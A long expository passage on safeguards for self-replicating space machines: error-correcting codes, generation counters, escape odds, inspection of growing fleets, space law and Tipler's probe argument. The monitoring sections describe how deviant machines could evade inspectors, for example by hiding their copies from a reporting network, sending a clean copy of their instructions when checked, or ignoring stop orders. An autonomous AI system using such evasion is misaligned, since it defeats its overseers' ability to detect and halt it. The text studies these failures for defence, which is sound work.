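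Storing everything three times is wasteful, and other codes need fewer extra bits. The Hamming (7,4) code adds three check bits to every four bits of data and can repair any one wrong bit among the seven. A stronger code in the standard for spacecraft adds 32 check symbols to 223 symbols of data and can repair up to 16 damaged symbols. Designers can nest codes inside one another to reach almost any error rate they want. But every code can repair only a limited number of errors, and beyond that limit an attempted repair can add more. For example, if two bits in a Hamming (7,4) block are wrong, the decoder changes a third bit that was correct.

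The longer the description, the better the error-correcting code must be. Ellery and Eiben aim for one error in a thousand trillion bits, which gives any given bit a one-in-a-billion chance of being corrupted in a million copyings. At that rate, a million copyings of a description as long as the memory in the 1980 design, 272 billion bits, would still produce about 270 faulty copies. Most of the errors would be harmless or would leave the machine unable to reproduce, and very few would disable its limits on replication.

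Spare information also takes up room. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) proposes storing the description in magnetic cores, small rings threaded on wires, which resist radiation well and were used in the Apollo guidance computer. The densest kind held about 2.5 million bits per cubic metre. At that density, 272 billion bits would cover the 1980 seed's 120-metre platform to a depth of nearly ten metres, and three versions to nearly thirty. Modern manufacturing might shrink the memory considerably, but Ellery calls that conjectural.

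Voting protects only the description, not the hardware that reads and carries out its instructions, however many versions the machine keeps. If a worn cutting tool makes every gear slightly too small, all three versions of the instructions still give the right size, so voting finds no error. If one of those gears goes into the offspring's cutting tool, the offspring may cut even less accurately. Kowald argues in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) that such faults could build up until copying fails. Ellery answers that precise measurement and calibration would catch them. The decoder is also hardware that a parent would have to build correctly in every offspring, and one design that Ellery and Eiben discuss uses 514 artificial neurons.

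Designers could instead make errors fatal. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, suggests a checksum, a number that the machine calculates from its whole description. If the result differs from the stored value, the new machine never starts. The check fails if the error lies in the part that does the checking. Ellery and Eiben consider a description in which any change would prevent reproduction. That would need no separate check, but nobody has written such a description for a factory.

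In 2019 Ellery and Eiben thought that a growing population of replicators would inevitably diverge, and that error-correcting codes might only delay this. By 2025 Ellery was more confident, writing that layers of codes combined with a generation limit can prevent mutation. He based this on the 2019 and 2022 papers, neither of which tested the safeguards on a machine that copies itself.

### The generation counter

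The generation limit comes from cell biology. Human chromosomes end in telomeres, thousands of repeats of the sequence TTAGGG that contain no instructions for making proteins. The machinery that copies DNA cannot copy the very end of a strand, so a telomere loses 50 to 200 letters each time the cell divides. A telomere starts with 10,000 to 15,000 letters, and the cell stops dividing when 4,000 to 6,000 remain. This allows about 50 divisions, a maximum that biologists call the Hayflick limit.

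Ellery would give each machine a tail of blank memory cells, one for each generation still allowed. A dividing cell turns into two new cells, both with shorter telomeres. A replicator, by contrast, still exists after it has made a copy, so the parent's tail has to shrink along with the offspring's. In each generation:

1. The parent physically removes one cell from its own tail.
2. A second counter determines how many offspring the parent may build before it must shorten its tail again, normally two.
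3. The parent assembles blank memory for the offspring, with a tail as short as its own now is.
4. The parent copies its instructions into the new memory.

The tail shrinks first, so a parent that breaks down halfway through a copy loses a generation rather than gaining one. Ellery prefers removing a physical cell to lowering a number in software because removal is more robust.

He described a simpler version to Universe Today, in which the copying head always skips the cell it starts on, so every copy is one cell shorter. Once the tail is gone, the next copy would lose the beginning of the real instructions. If the designers put a function the machine needs there, that copy would not work.

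Cancer cells show how a counter can fail. The cells of 85 to 90% of human tumours make telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres. The cells that give rise to eggs and sperm need this enzyme, so every cell in the body has the gene for it, but most adult cells keep it switched off. Another 10 to 15% of cancers lengthen their telomeres by copying from other telomeres. Many cancers also stop responding to short telomeres. The gene p53 normally helps to halt division or kill the cell when a telomere gets too short, but it is mutated in up to half the cases of most kinds of cancer.

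Ellery finds the closest parallel to cancer in the second counter, a tail that shortens as the machine replicates. He considers the tail reliable when each machine builds one offspring per generation. With two, both offspring need tails of the same length, so the machine needs an extra device, such as a toggle switch, to control when it stops. If the switch sticks, the parent can keep building offspring without shortening its tail again, which he calls "exactly analogous" to cancer.

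If the offspring don't inherit the fault, one machine has too many offspring, but their counters all work. If they do inherit it, the tail still limits how many generations can follow, but nothing limits the number of machines in each generation. If a machine with the heritable fault has 19 cells left, and it and all its descendants make one copy a year, there would be about 480 billion of them after 40 years and the number would still be rising. Working counters would have stopped the family at about 1.2 billion.

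The second counter may not be worth this risk. Ellery includes it because a fleet of 1.5 million takes 13 generations if each machine makes two copies, compared with 20 or 21 if each makes one. But if a machine builds its copies one after another, 13 two-copy generations take 26 building periods, while 21 one-copy generations take 21 and produce a larger fleet. The second counter saves time only if a machine can build two copies at once almost as fast as one.

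One weakness of the tail is that a machine could lengthen it, much as telomerase lengthens telomeres. To build offspring, every parent must be able to make blank memory cells and assemble them into a tail. Every machine therefore has the equipment to lengthen a tail, and only its instructions prevent it from doing so.

As a last resort, Ellery would store a computer virus in the memory, to be triggered when a machine starts a third copy in one generation. The virus would attack the stored weights from which the machine prints its neural circuits. Setting them all to zero would cut every connection, but thin metal whiskers sometimes grow across gaps in electronics and might restore the connections. He therefore suggests using weights that make a network output only its own weights, leaving it useless for anything else. However, the trigger depends on a correct count of the offspring, so the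 virus may never start if the second counter has stopped counting.

### The chance that one machine escapes

Suppose that each machine makes two copies in its lifetime and then stops, and that the tail allows 20 generations after the first machine. The whole lineage then contains

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^20 = 2^21 − 1 = 2,097,151 machines

and making them takes 2,097,150 copyings. If the counter has a chance f of failing at each copying, the chance of at least one failure in N copyings is

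1 − (1 − f)^N

which is close to N × f when that product is small. If the counter fails once in a hundred million copyings, the chance is about 2%. A failure here means a lasting fault that the offspring inherit. A counter that merely skipped one step would give that branch one extra generation.

Half of all copying takes place in the last generation, so allowing 19 generations instead of 20 would halve both the fleet and the risk. Sitaker points out that larger machines also help, because there are fewer chances for error. Two million factories of 100 tonnes each have the same mass as 210 billion one-kilogram machines, and building the small machines would produce about 2,100 failures at the same rate.

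The limit of two copies in a lifetime matters a great deal. In Ellery's own scheme, parents continue to copy alongside their offspring until their tails run out, so the population after i generations with r offspring per generation is

P = (1 + r)^i

With two offspring, 20 generations would give about 3.5 billion machines instead of 2.1 million. The same counter would fail about 35 times, making at least one escape almost certain. For exploring the galaxy, Ellery suggests 24 generations, which by this formula would produce 282 billion machines. He gives 424 billion, apparently because he adds the totals for successive generations and so counts surviving parents more than once.

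The 2% also covers only failures during copying. Afterwards, about a million machines of the last generation must remain unable to copy themselves for as long as they run. If each had a one-in-a-hundred-million chance per year of losing its limit, through damage or a bad repair, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 1% in any year and roughly 40% over fifty years. Shutting the machines down completely after their last useful job would avoid this risk.

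Nobody has measured how often a machine's generation counter would fail. Guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health set a maximum escape rate of one in a hundred million for engineered microbes, but single safeguards often exceed that. *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* reports average escape rates of about 2 in a million to 3 in 100,000 for 18 bacterial strains, though most measurements were at the limit of what the test could detect. The comparison is loose because these rates are per cell, not per copying, but a counter that failed twice in a million copyings would let about four machines escape from a lineage of 2.1 million.

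Wiley expects engineers to do far better. He estimates that exploring the galaxy would take about 100 billion copyings, while the cells of a human body divide about 10,000 trillion times in a lifetime, a hundred thousand times as many. Many people never get cancer, so even if replicators were no better protected than cells, the risk from exploring the whole galaxy should be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk. This assumes that a replicator would be as safe per copying as a human cell. If every person developed exactly one cancer, the rate would be one in 10,000 trillion divisions. At one failure per hundred million copyings, exploring the galaxy would produce a thousand escapes.

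Few cells become cancerous, because a cancer usually has to overcome several barriers and the body can destroy abnormal cells. Wiley thinks deliberate design should do at least as well, since evolution works without planning. This is a reasonable long-term hope, but cells' safeguards have also been tested over a very long period of evolution.

### Safeguards that fail together

If safeguards fail independently, their failure rates multiply. Suppose a second safeguard stops all but one in a thousand of the machines whose counters fail. The 2% chance of an escape then drops to 0.002%. But if one counter failure in ten comes from a fault that also disables the second safeguard, the chance is about 0.2%, a hundred times higher.

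Experiments on microbes suggest that shared faults are a serious problem. Gallagher and colleagues altered *E. coli* so that it could make certain essential proteins only when given synthetic chemicals. They then added safeguards and counted the cells that grew without the chemicals.

| Safeguards | Cells that escaped |
|---|---|
| One essential gene under control | About 1 in a million |
| Two essential genes, with a shared repressor | No improvement |
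| One essential gene, with spare copies of the repressor's gene and a stronger supply of it | About 1 in 20 million |
| Two essential genes with different repressors, plus spare copies | Fewer than 1 in 2 billion |
| Two essential genes, spare copies and an enzyme that cuts up the cell's DNA | None among about 790 billion |

Two independent safeguards that each fail in one cell in a million should let about one cell in a trillion escape. But these two safeguards shared a repressor, a protein that switches genes off. The second safeguard made no difference because one mutation in the repressor's gene stopped it from switching off either essential gene.

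Some escaped cells also had a mutation in *mutS*, a gene that helps to repair copying errors. Such damage makes every other mutation more likely, including those that disable a safeguard. Ellery notes that losing this kind of repair can raise mutation rates in cancers to 100 to 1,000 times their usual level. A replicator's equivalent is a faulty decoder. If a whole lineage inherited a decoder that made counter failures a thousand times as common, 2.1 million copyings would produce about 21 escapes, compared with a 2% chance of a single escape otherwise.

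Even in the strain with different repressors, escaped cells appeared 72 hours after the researchers put about a billion cells into a litre of medium without the chemicals. Gallagher and colleagues suspect that some cells survived without multiplying, which gave them time to escape the safeguards one after another. Halted machines that are still switched on could escape their safeguards in the same way.

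Combining different kinds of safeguard works better. Chang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *A robust yeast biocontainment system with two-layered regulation switch*, made yeast that needed both an artificial amino acid and the sugar galactose. Yeast escapes these two controls through different mutations, and none of roughly 900 million cells escaped. Testing that many cells is not enough to show whether the combined failure rate is the product of the two separate rates. Galactose also occurs in nature, so the galactose control might not work outside the laboratory.

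*Synthetic biology approaches to biological containment*, a review, concludes that layers of containment have additive effects but no synergy. *Reprogramming secretion systems in Klebsiella quasipneumoniae* warns against multiplying escape rates that come from different organisms and tests. The designer of a replicator would have to test all the safeguards together in the complete machine, and directly observing a failure rate of one in a hundred million would require hundreds of millions of copies.

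Several of Ellery's safeguards share parts. The instructions for shortening the tail, the weights and the virus all depend on the same kind of magnetic memory, and the same head copies them. The codes and the counter also rely on each other. Ellery and Eiben suggest voting to protect the generation limit, but they expect copying errors to appear eventually if the population outgrows that limit, and they remark that the argument has "come full circle". A design mistake would be worse, because every machine would have it from the start. If there is a 1% chance that the designers overlooked a way round the counter, more accurate copying would not reduce it.

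Apart from central manufacture, the supply switches are the most independent of the six safeguards. A mutant with a broken counter and a faulty decoder still needs salt, and the salt comes from people whose equipment it has not copied. However, someone has to notice the mutant before they can stop its deliveries. The switches would also be no help with an interstellar probe. Ellery accepts that, of the safeguards he and Eiben had relied on most, only the error-correcting codes would work for such a probe. It would have to depend on codes, counters and a stored virus, all of which it builds and copies itself.

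## Inspecting a growing fleet in the solar system

Monitors, which may be people, instruments or AI systems, look for mutants by checking whether a colony keeps to its permitted behaviour. Within the solar system, they can visit the machines, photograph them from orbit and get an answer to a message in little more than an hour at most. Their main difficulty is that the fleet can double every year while the number of inspectors stays the same.

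### Coverage and sampling

Suppose monitors can inspect 1,000 machines a year and the fleet starts with 1,000. They can inspect every machine in the first year. If the fleet doubles annually, it passes a million machines after ten years, and 1,000 inspections cover only about 0.1% of it.

A sample can still reveal a lot. If a share f of the machines carries some fault, the chance that n random inspections all miss it is (1 − f)^n. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty machine, the monitors must bring that figure down to 5%, which takes

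n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3/f

inspections. A variant that makes up 1% of the fleet takes about 300, and the size of the fleet hardly matters. A variant that makes up 0.1% takes about 3,000, or three years of work. These figures assume that inspectors always recognise the fault. If they overlook it half the time, they need twice as many inspections.

Sampling is impractical in a large fleet when only one machine is deviant. The chance of finding it equals the share of the fleet inspected, so in a fleet of a million, monitors would have to inspect 950,000 machines for a 95% chance of finding it, which would take 950 years at 1,000 inspections a year.

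In practice, the monitors would find the fault only after it had spread. Suppose the makers have halted a million machines, but one mutant keeps copying itself and its line doubles every year. With 1,000 random inspections a year, the monitors would need about eleven years to have a 95% chance of inspecting a machine from that line. By then the line would number about 2,000. To have the same chance of finding it by the time it reached 100 machines, they would need about 21,000 inspections a year.

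The line also keeps growing until someone stops it. During a delay D it multiplies by

2^(D/T)

where T is the doubling time. If another three years pass before the monitors can act, 2,000 machines become 16,000. They must then find all of them, because a single survivor could rebuild the same number in 14 years.

Good records would make this search much easier. If every machine kept a list of its parent and offspring, inspectors who found one deviant could trace its relatives instead of sampling at random. The Foresight Guidelines of 1999–2000, safety rules for nanotechnology that Freitas and Merkle helped draft, call for traceable replicators that generate audit trails. But the records would be least reliable in deviant machines, since a fault or a thief that altered a machine could also alter its records.

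The figure of 1,000 inspections is only an assumption, and a rich colony could pay for more. If one remote inspection takes a working day, about 4,500 people could inspect a million machines a year, but a billion machines would require 4.5 million people. The 1980 NASA team planned a field of at most 326 factories, and fewer than twenty people could inspect each factory every month. The owners could also forbid any machine to copy itself until an inspector has passed it. Inspection would then always keep up, but only because this rule would prevent the fleet from growing exponentially.

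### Inspectors that replicate

The other way to keep up with the fleet is to let the inspectors multiply too. If a colony builds one inspecting machine for every 1,000 factories, and each can make 1,000 inspections a year, every factory can be inspected once a year however large the fleet becomes. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), the NASA study's chapter on replication, lists inspection, construction and repair among the established theoretical abilities of machines, and suggests that such strategies may be vital to a working replicator.

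The inspectors have to multiply as fast as the factories. If the inspectors doubled every thirteen months and the factories every twelve, coverage would fall to about a third of its initial level in twenty years. When a colony is meant to produce metal quickly, there is a reason to let this happen, since every inspector uses material that could have gone into a factory.

Inherited faults are harder to deal with. An inspector built in the same plant as the factories may carry the same faulty decoder, or compare each machine with a reference description that contains the same error. It would then pass every machine that has the fault. If each inspector misses a certain fault one time in ten, three inspectors whose mistakes are independent would all miss it only one time in a thousand. But if the inspectors all inherited an inability to detect the fault, they would miss it every time, however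 many of them there were.

The inspecting machines are also replicators, so someone must check them too. A million factories need 1,000 inspecting machines, few enough for human monitors to examine every year at the original rate. But a billion factories need a million inspecting machines, which would need 1,000 further machines to inspect them. Each layer reduces the human work a thousandfold but adds another place where a fault could go unnoticed.

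The designers could reduce the faults that inspectors share with the fleet by giving the inspectors a different design, a separate memory and their own manufacturing plant, which should not be able to build factories. This would be expensive, because the colony would need two industrial systems. Keeping the two systems separate for long would also be hard, since both would probably use the same metals, motors and repair robots.

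### Signs visible from a distance

Monitors can see from orbit that a colony is growing. Copying the leanest factory that the 1980 team considered would take about 4,500 tonnes of lunar soil. Digging that much to a depth of one metre would leave a pit roughly 50 metres square. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed the Moon at around a metre per pixel, so a similar camera could easily find such a pit.

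The amount a colony digs does not show what it makes, since an ordinary mine that exports metal would leave similar pits. Monitors could compare the soil removed with the goods delivered and try to account for the difference, but the comparison would have to be very accurate, because in a colony that builds 1,000 factories a year, one unauthorised factory adds only 0.1% to the digging.

How well waste heat reveals a factory depends on the factory's location and power source. A solar-powered factory on the Moon gives off little extra heat, because the bare ground would have absorbed most of the same sunlight. A nuclear-powered factory would stand out at night. If it used 1.7 megawatts, like the 1980 seed, and released the heat evenly from a platform 120 metres across, each square metre would emit about 150 watts, more than twenty times as much as the cold ground around it.

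On an asteroid, the same factory might escape notice for years. A dark asteroid one kilometre across, in the middle of the main belt, absorbs about 140 megawatts of sunlight and radiates it again as heat. One nuclear factory would add just over 1% to that heat, which an astronomer could easily attribute to a small error in the estimate of the asteroid's size. After six doublings, 64 factories would add about 75%, and the asteroid would look distinctly too warm.

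Launches are the most important activity to monitor, because a colony that never launches anything stays on one body. Rocket exhaust is bright and telescopes can follow whatever leaves, but an electric catapult would produce no exhaust, and a small cargo in the asteroid belt would be faint. Launches would also be a weaker warning once they became routine, since an unauthorised seed could leave among hundreds of legitimate payloads.

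Inspectors could roughly count the transmitters from their radio traffic, but many designs would not use radio. Infrared lasers need less power, and their narrow beams are unlikely to reach an outsider.

None of these signs reveals a change in the machines' instructions. A factory that no longer responds to a stop order digs the same pits and gives off the same heat as its neighbours. Monitors could have it transmit a randomly chosen part of its memory and compare that with the approved version. This should catch many accidental errors, but someone who altered the machine on purpose could leave a copy of the original instructions for it to send. Even a perfect match would not prove the machine safe. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *Robotic Networks Among the Stars* (2012) argued that engineers can make sure a replicator's program never changes, but not that it does exactly what they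 intended.

Drills might expose some of these hidden faults. If the owners ordered an unannounced halt for a few days, satellites could detect which machines kept working, and one satellite can monitor a great many machines. A mutant that ignores stop orders would stand out during the drill, before it had a chance to outgrow the others. Drills would not catch a machine that stopped for short halts but not for a permanent one.

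### Light delay and flight time

Light delay, the time a signal takes to cross a distance, limits how quickly monitors can notice an event and respond. Within the solar system, this delay is short compared with any plausible doubling time for the fleet. Flights take far longer than signals. A trip to Mars takes about seven months, and NASA's Dawn spacecraft took almost four years to reach the asteroid Vesta.

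| Destination | One-way light delay | Flight time | Growth of a colony during the flight, if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 3 to 5 days | About 1% or less |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | About 7 months | 1.5 times |
| Main asteroid belt | 9 to 36 minutes | About 4 years | 16 times |

The figure for Mars is a best case because efficient launch opportunities come only every 26 months. If the monitors had just missed one, a colony that doubles every year would grow nearly sevenfold before they arrived. A signal takes at most about 72 minutes to travel to the asteroid belt and back, and the same colony would grow by about 0.01% in that time.

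Within the solar system, a stop order arrives almost at once, but a machine that ignores it could have years to multiply before anyone gets there. Monitors could shorten that delay by stationing inspectors near each colony in advance. Between stars, the signal itself takes years to arrive, and the former diplomat Michael Michaud points out that it would take more years to learn whether a probe had obeyed.

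Light delay also affects safety indirectly. A person on Earth can steer a lunar robot with a lag of under three seconds, but a robot in the asteroid belt has to make most of its own decisions. The most distant colonies would therefore need the most independent robots, which would also be the most able to bypass their own limits.

### Mathews's reporting network

A fleet could also monitor itself. Mathews (2011), in *From Here to ET*, argued that exploring even the asteroid belt efficiently would require self-replicating spacecraft and communication systems to link them. The belt had more than 500,000 known objects in 2012, so monitors visiting 1,000 a year would have needed more than 500 years to inspect each one once.

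John Mathews, an electrical engineer at Penn State, calls these machines exobots. *Finding ET may require giant robotic leap* (2012), a university news release, describes his plan to build the first ones on the Moon, where gravity is weak and material is available. The exobots would begin by clearing space debris and tracking more than 1,200 asteroids that pass close to Earth. Mathews thought engineers already had all the technology except a compact power source. That was optimistic, because the machines would have to manufacture their own parts.

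Each exobot would need its exact position and the time to work out where its neighbours were and aim an infrared laser at them. NASA's MESSENGER spacecraft has already exchanged laser signals with Earth across 24 million kilometres, according to Centauri Dreams. Mathews expected later links to span up to a few hundred times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Messages would pass from machine to machine along several routes, so new instructions could reach every generation much faster than a spacecraft could.

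Mathews designed the network to send discoveries home, but it could also carry reports of misbehaviour. The number of machines able to monitor others would grow with the fleet, and a report could bypass a faulty relay if another route existed. Each new machine would also have to join the network. One reader of Centauri Dreams suggested that the machine that built it would connect it and give it the locations of related machines, which would provide monitors with a running list of new machines.

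That list would depend on each parent reporting its copies accurately. If a mutant did not report its copies, no neighbour would know where to aim a laser, and the copies could remain outside the network indefinitely. Outsiders would not overhear them either. Mathews argues that the beams would be so narrow that astronomers near another star would struggle to detect them, and he offers this as a reason why searches for alien signals have found nothing.

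The network could also spread a faulty or forged instruction to every machine. Ellery and Eiben's ban on transmission between replicators is meant to prevent this, but it would also rule out mutual reporting. Machines might instead send fixed-format status reports to relays that people control, and receive nothing from one another. Reports would then have fewer alternative routes, but a changed program would spread less easily.

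### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

Monitors need a legal right to inspect as well as the means. The main source of that right is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Its Article VI makes each State responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the State. Continuing supervision suits a replicator quite well, because permission to land the first factory should not determine what the thousandth may do. But the article sets no number or frequency of inspections, so a State that examined 0.1% of a fleet each year could plausibly claim to be supervising it.

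Supervision of much simpler spacecraft already has gaps. The Belfer Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, gives the example of two American spacecraft sent to service an ageing satellite. The Federal Aviation Administration licensed the launch, but the United States had no process for licensing the rendezvous, docking and servicing that followed. No single agency had the authority to approve and supervise the removal of debris either. These gaps matter for a lunar factory because it would do nearly all its risky work after launch.

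Article VI gives the duty to the "appropriate" State without defining the word. *Outer Space Liability for Damages*, an entry in a legal encyclopedia, explains that on a broad reading several States may be responsible for one private activity. A colony could then have more inspectors, or each government might leave inspection to another.

Other countries have some rights of their own. Article XII opens all stations, installations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of other States that are party to the treaty. This is an unusually generous rule, but it has several limits:

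- Access depends on reciprocity, and the visitors must give reasonable advance notice. A colony could use that time to stop or hide an unauthorised production line.
- The rule covers only the Moon and other celestial bodies. A factory floating in orbit falls outside it.
- The article mentions facilities and equipment but gives visitors no express right to read a machine's stored instructions, which are what an inspector would most need to see.

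Under Article XI, States agree to publish the nature, conduct, locations and results of their activities, but only as far as is "feasible and practicable". Under Article IX, a State that has reason to expect harmful interference from its own project must consult others before it proceeds. Other States may also request a consultation, but the treaty gives them no veto. Any State can leave the treaty on one year's notice, during which a fleet with a one-year doubling time would double in size.

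### Machines made from lunar soil

The treaty's rules on control and liability apply to launched objects. Article VII makes a State liable for damage caused by an object if the State launched it, procured its launch, or provided the territory or facility from which it was launched. Article VIII gives the State that registers a launched object jurisdiction and control over it. The first factory on the Moon clearly qualifies as a launched object, but it is uncertain whether the copies it builds do, since nobody launched them.

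How to inspect a growing fleet is becoming a practical question even without replicators. *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* (Kovac, August 2026) reported that Musk had presented the plans to investors. *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that by November the company also planned to compete for $10 billion in NASA contracts for a lunar base.

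A satellite made on the Moon is probably the easier case. Mineiro and Lal (2014), in *Legal Uncertainties Related to Additive Manufacturing in Space*, knew of no State that had registered anything made in space, but they noted that the United States had registered objects released from the International Space Station. This suggests that a space station can count as a launch facility. If a lunar factory also counts as one, its satellites become launched objects when they leave. This reasoning doesn't cover a second factory that stays on the ground beside the first.

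*Space Products and Space-Made Products* (Muzyka, 2023) defines a space object as a human-made device that someone has launched into space or landed on a celestial body. A factory assembled on the Moon from lunar metal has been neither launched nor landed, so it does not meet this definition. Article VIII mentions objects "constructed on a celestial body", but according to *Back to the Future* (Leterre, 2020), the phrase only preserves ownership that someone already held on Earth. It therefore does not settle who owns a thing made from lunar soil, even if the printer that made it came from Earth.

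Leterre would fill the gap with specification, a principle of Roman law under which a person who makes a new object from someone else's material owns the new object, as when a tailor makes clothes from another person's cloth. The rule would have to apply to every generation of replicators. The company that owns the first factory would count as the maker of the second and therefore own it, which would make the company the maker of the third as well. This seems workable and would at least identify who has the right to switch a machine off, but it would not by itself give any State jurisdiction.

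*To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before* (Perry, 2026) concludes that an object built from material found in space has no State of registry under the treaty, so incidents on board fall into "a seemingly lawless territory". However, a structure assembled in space from registered Earth-made components remains under the jurisdiction of the State that registered them.

Vitamin parts might therefore give a State some legal control over a factory. If a factory is 99% lunar but runs on chips imported from Earth, its State could argue that the chips are enough to preserve that control. The argument is weak because, as Perry points out, cargo often has no registration of its own and normally loses its link to the transport vessel once unloaded. It would fail completely at full closure, when the factory makes all its own parts.

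A stronger argument relies on Article VI, which covers activities, not just launched objects. The Robotics Law Journal (2020) concludes that a State could be responsible for a robot that its national built, owned or operated, as well as one it launched. If a company runs a lunar colony, its State should have to supervise the colony whatever the machines are made of. This reading seems the most sensible, but it is less convincing once the company has closed and its machines keep copying themselves with no operator. *The Interstellar Ethics of Self-Replicating Probes* (Cooper, 2014) argues that people must take responsibility for what such machines do, but this moral duty does not determine which government must send inspectors.

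Perry suggests extending registration to objects not launched from Earth. Either the States involved would agree on one of them as the State of registry, or the operators would register with a country of their choice, as shipowners do. Letting operators choose would spare companies long negotiations between governments, but a company that wanted little supervision could pick the country that offered the least. Monitors would benefit most from having a complete list, because any machine missing from it would be unauthorised.

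Governments have not agreed on anything so specific. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) describes a new draft of principles on space resources that a United Nations working group published in September 2026. The principles are non-binding and still under negotiation, with six meetings planned before the group's parent committee on space law meets in April 2027.

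### Allowing only safe replicators

Freitas and Merkle would rely more on banning machines that could start runaway replication than on detecting it. They recommend that nobody build a replicator unless it is inherently safe, and that national and international law punish anyone who builds an unsafe one. They call a replicator inherently safe if its design can neither survive mutation nor evolve, and if it does not compete with living things for resources.

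The Moon is lifeless, so a replicator there competes with no living thing. It is much harder to show that the replicator cannot survive any mutation. Freitas and Merkle would add dozens of other safeguards until the chance of failure was as low as the designers wanted. Reaching that low a chance depends on the safeguards failing independently, which the experiments on bacteria give some reason to doubt.

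The Foresight Guidelines are stricter about where replication may happen, stating that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. A lunar factory is meant to copy itself from natural soil, so a literal reading would forbid one with full closure. A factory that still needed chips from Earth might comply. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the Guidelines were perhaps "a bit too cautious", but added that people could relax them with experience, as biologists had relaxed their rules on recombinant DNA.

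Termination dates would ease the counting problem more than any other safety device the Guidelines list. Each machine would stop on a set date unless a monitor inspected it and renewed its permit. With 1,000 inspections a year and ten-year permits, the working fleet could not exceed 10,000 machines unless some had broken clocks or forged permits. Monitors could look for those machines from orbit, since they would still be digging after they should have stopped.

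A ban also draws attention to the stage when inspection is easiest, before the first seed leaves Earth. At that stage there is only one machine, inspectors can take it apart, and its makers need a government's permission to launch it. Inspectors could find a missing limit or a faulty stop switch before every descendant inherited it, though they could not find mutations that arise later. Most of this opportunity would disappear once lunar factories could build and launch new seeds themselves.

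Legislators have shown some interest in such rules but have not acted on it. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a nanotechnology bill that called for a study of possible safety standards, covering self-replicating machines and their release into natural environments. Freitas and Merkle regret that the final law required only a one-time study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing.

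## Tipler against Sagan and Newman: would anyone build such probes?

Inspectors could reach a colony in the asteroid belt within a few years, but they could not keep up with a fleet spreading between the stars, so its makers would have to decide before launch whether to trust it permanently. In the early 1980s, scientists argued over what other civilisations would have decided. Frank Tipler, then in the mathematics department at Berkeley, argued that at least one would have launched replicating probes, and that their absence therefore shows we are alone. The astronomer Carl Sagan and his co-author William Newman replied that any prudent civilisation would refuse to launch them.

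### Tipler's argument

In 1975 Michael Hart had argued from the absence of aliens on Earth that nobody else has colonised the galaxy. Tipler strengthened this argument by adding replicators. Tipler (1981) sets out his reasoning in *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, the Catalan translation of his 1980 paper. It amounts to this:

1. Any civilisation that can send radio messages between stars can also build a replicating probe, or will be able to within about a century, and can afford to launch it.
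2. One successful launch is enough, because the probes make all the later copies themselves.
3. The probes would reach every star in 4 to 300 million years, a small part of the galaxy's age.
4. At least one civilisation with the means to launch would do so.
5. No such probes are in the solar system.
6. Therefore no other such civilisation has arisen in our galaxy.

Tipler supported the first step with the principle of mediocrity, the assumption that our development is typical. He pointed out that people who search for alien radio signals already rely on it, since without it they have no reason to expect aliens to use radio. If we are typical, a civilisation with radio telescopes also has rockets and computers at least as good as ours. Computer experts of the time expected a self-copying machine of human-level intelligence within a hundred years, so Tipler assumed every radio civilisation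 would have one.

The rockets of the 1970s would be enough for the first launch. A craft that used Jupiter's gravity to dive towards the Sun, and fired its engine at the closest point, could leave the solar system at about 90 kilometres a second, or 0.03% of light speed, and reach the nearest stars in 10,000 to 100,000 years. A fusion-powered probe would be far quicker, but Tipler estimated that one able to stop at its target would cost about a hundred times the yearly output of the United States, nearly all of it for fuel. He therefore proposed sending a slow probe with the plans for fast ones, which it would build and fuel from local material when it arrived. Three slow probes, enough to make total failure very unlikely, would cost about three billion dollars, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme. The price is low because the probes are slow, but they would have to survive at least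 10,000 years in flight, and Marinko's doubts about ageing machinery apply most strongly to that journey.

After that, the fleet's speed depends on copying as well as flight. If neighbouring stars are a distance d apart, probes fly at speed v and each needs a time t to copy itself and its ship, the fleet advances at

d / (d/v + t)

Tipler assumed that stars are five light-years apart, that probes travel at 5% of light speed, and that copying takes 100 years. Each step then takes 200 years, and the fleet crosses the galaxy in 4 million years. If every probe were as slow as the first, the crossing would take about 300 million years.

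The hardest claim to establish is that somebody would launch such probes. Tipler argued that nearly every reason for sending radio messages is also a reason for sending probes. The senders of a probe don't have to guess which frequency the other side listens to, and the probe can find beings who never invented radio. If all else failed, it could build a "Drink Coca-Cola" sign a thousand miles wide in orbit round their planet. The first civilisation in the galaxy might wait millions of years for a radio reply, but a probe would send back information about another star within 10,000 years. Tipler also thought that living things tend to spread into new surroundings, so some group in some species would try, if only to outlive its own star.

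Tipler used the absence of probes to limit the chance that a star produces a civilisation that launches them. About 100 billion stars are old enough for such probes to have reached us, and none have come. He concluded that the chance is at most one in 100 billion per star, which gives an expected total of one civilisation in the galaxy, our own.

This limit is slightly too strict. If p were 3/N, there would still be a 5% chance that nobody had launched a probe. The limit also counts only civilisations that launch. If a share q of all civilisations launch probes, as many as 3/q could have existed with the same 5% chance that none had launched. That would be 3,000 civilisations if one in a thousand launches, and three million if one in a million does. Tipler's conclusion therefore depends heavily on q, which he could estimate only by guessing at alien motives.

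### A thousand years per copy

Tipler assumed a copying time without designing the machine. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, outlined one in enough detail to estimate how long a generation would take. Freitas started from Daedalus, a British design for a fusion-powered craft that would fly past Barnard's star, six light-years away. His version, REPRO, has to stop there. It must carry fuel for braking, and then much more fuel to get the braking fuel up to speed. Fully fuelled, it weighs 10.7 million tonnes, about 200 times as much as Daedalus, and nearly 95% of that is deuterium and helium-3. The mission runs as follows:

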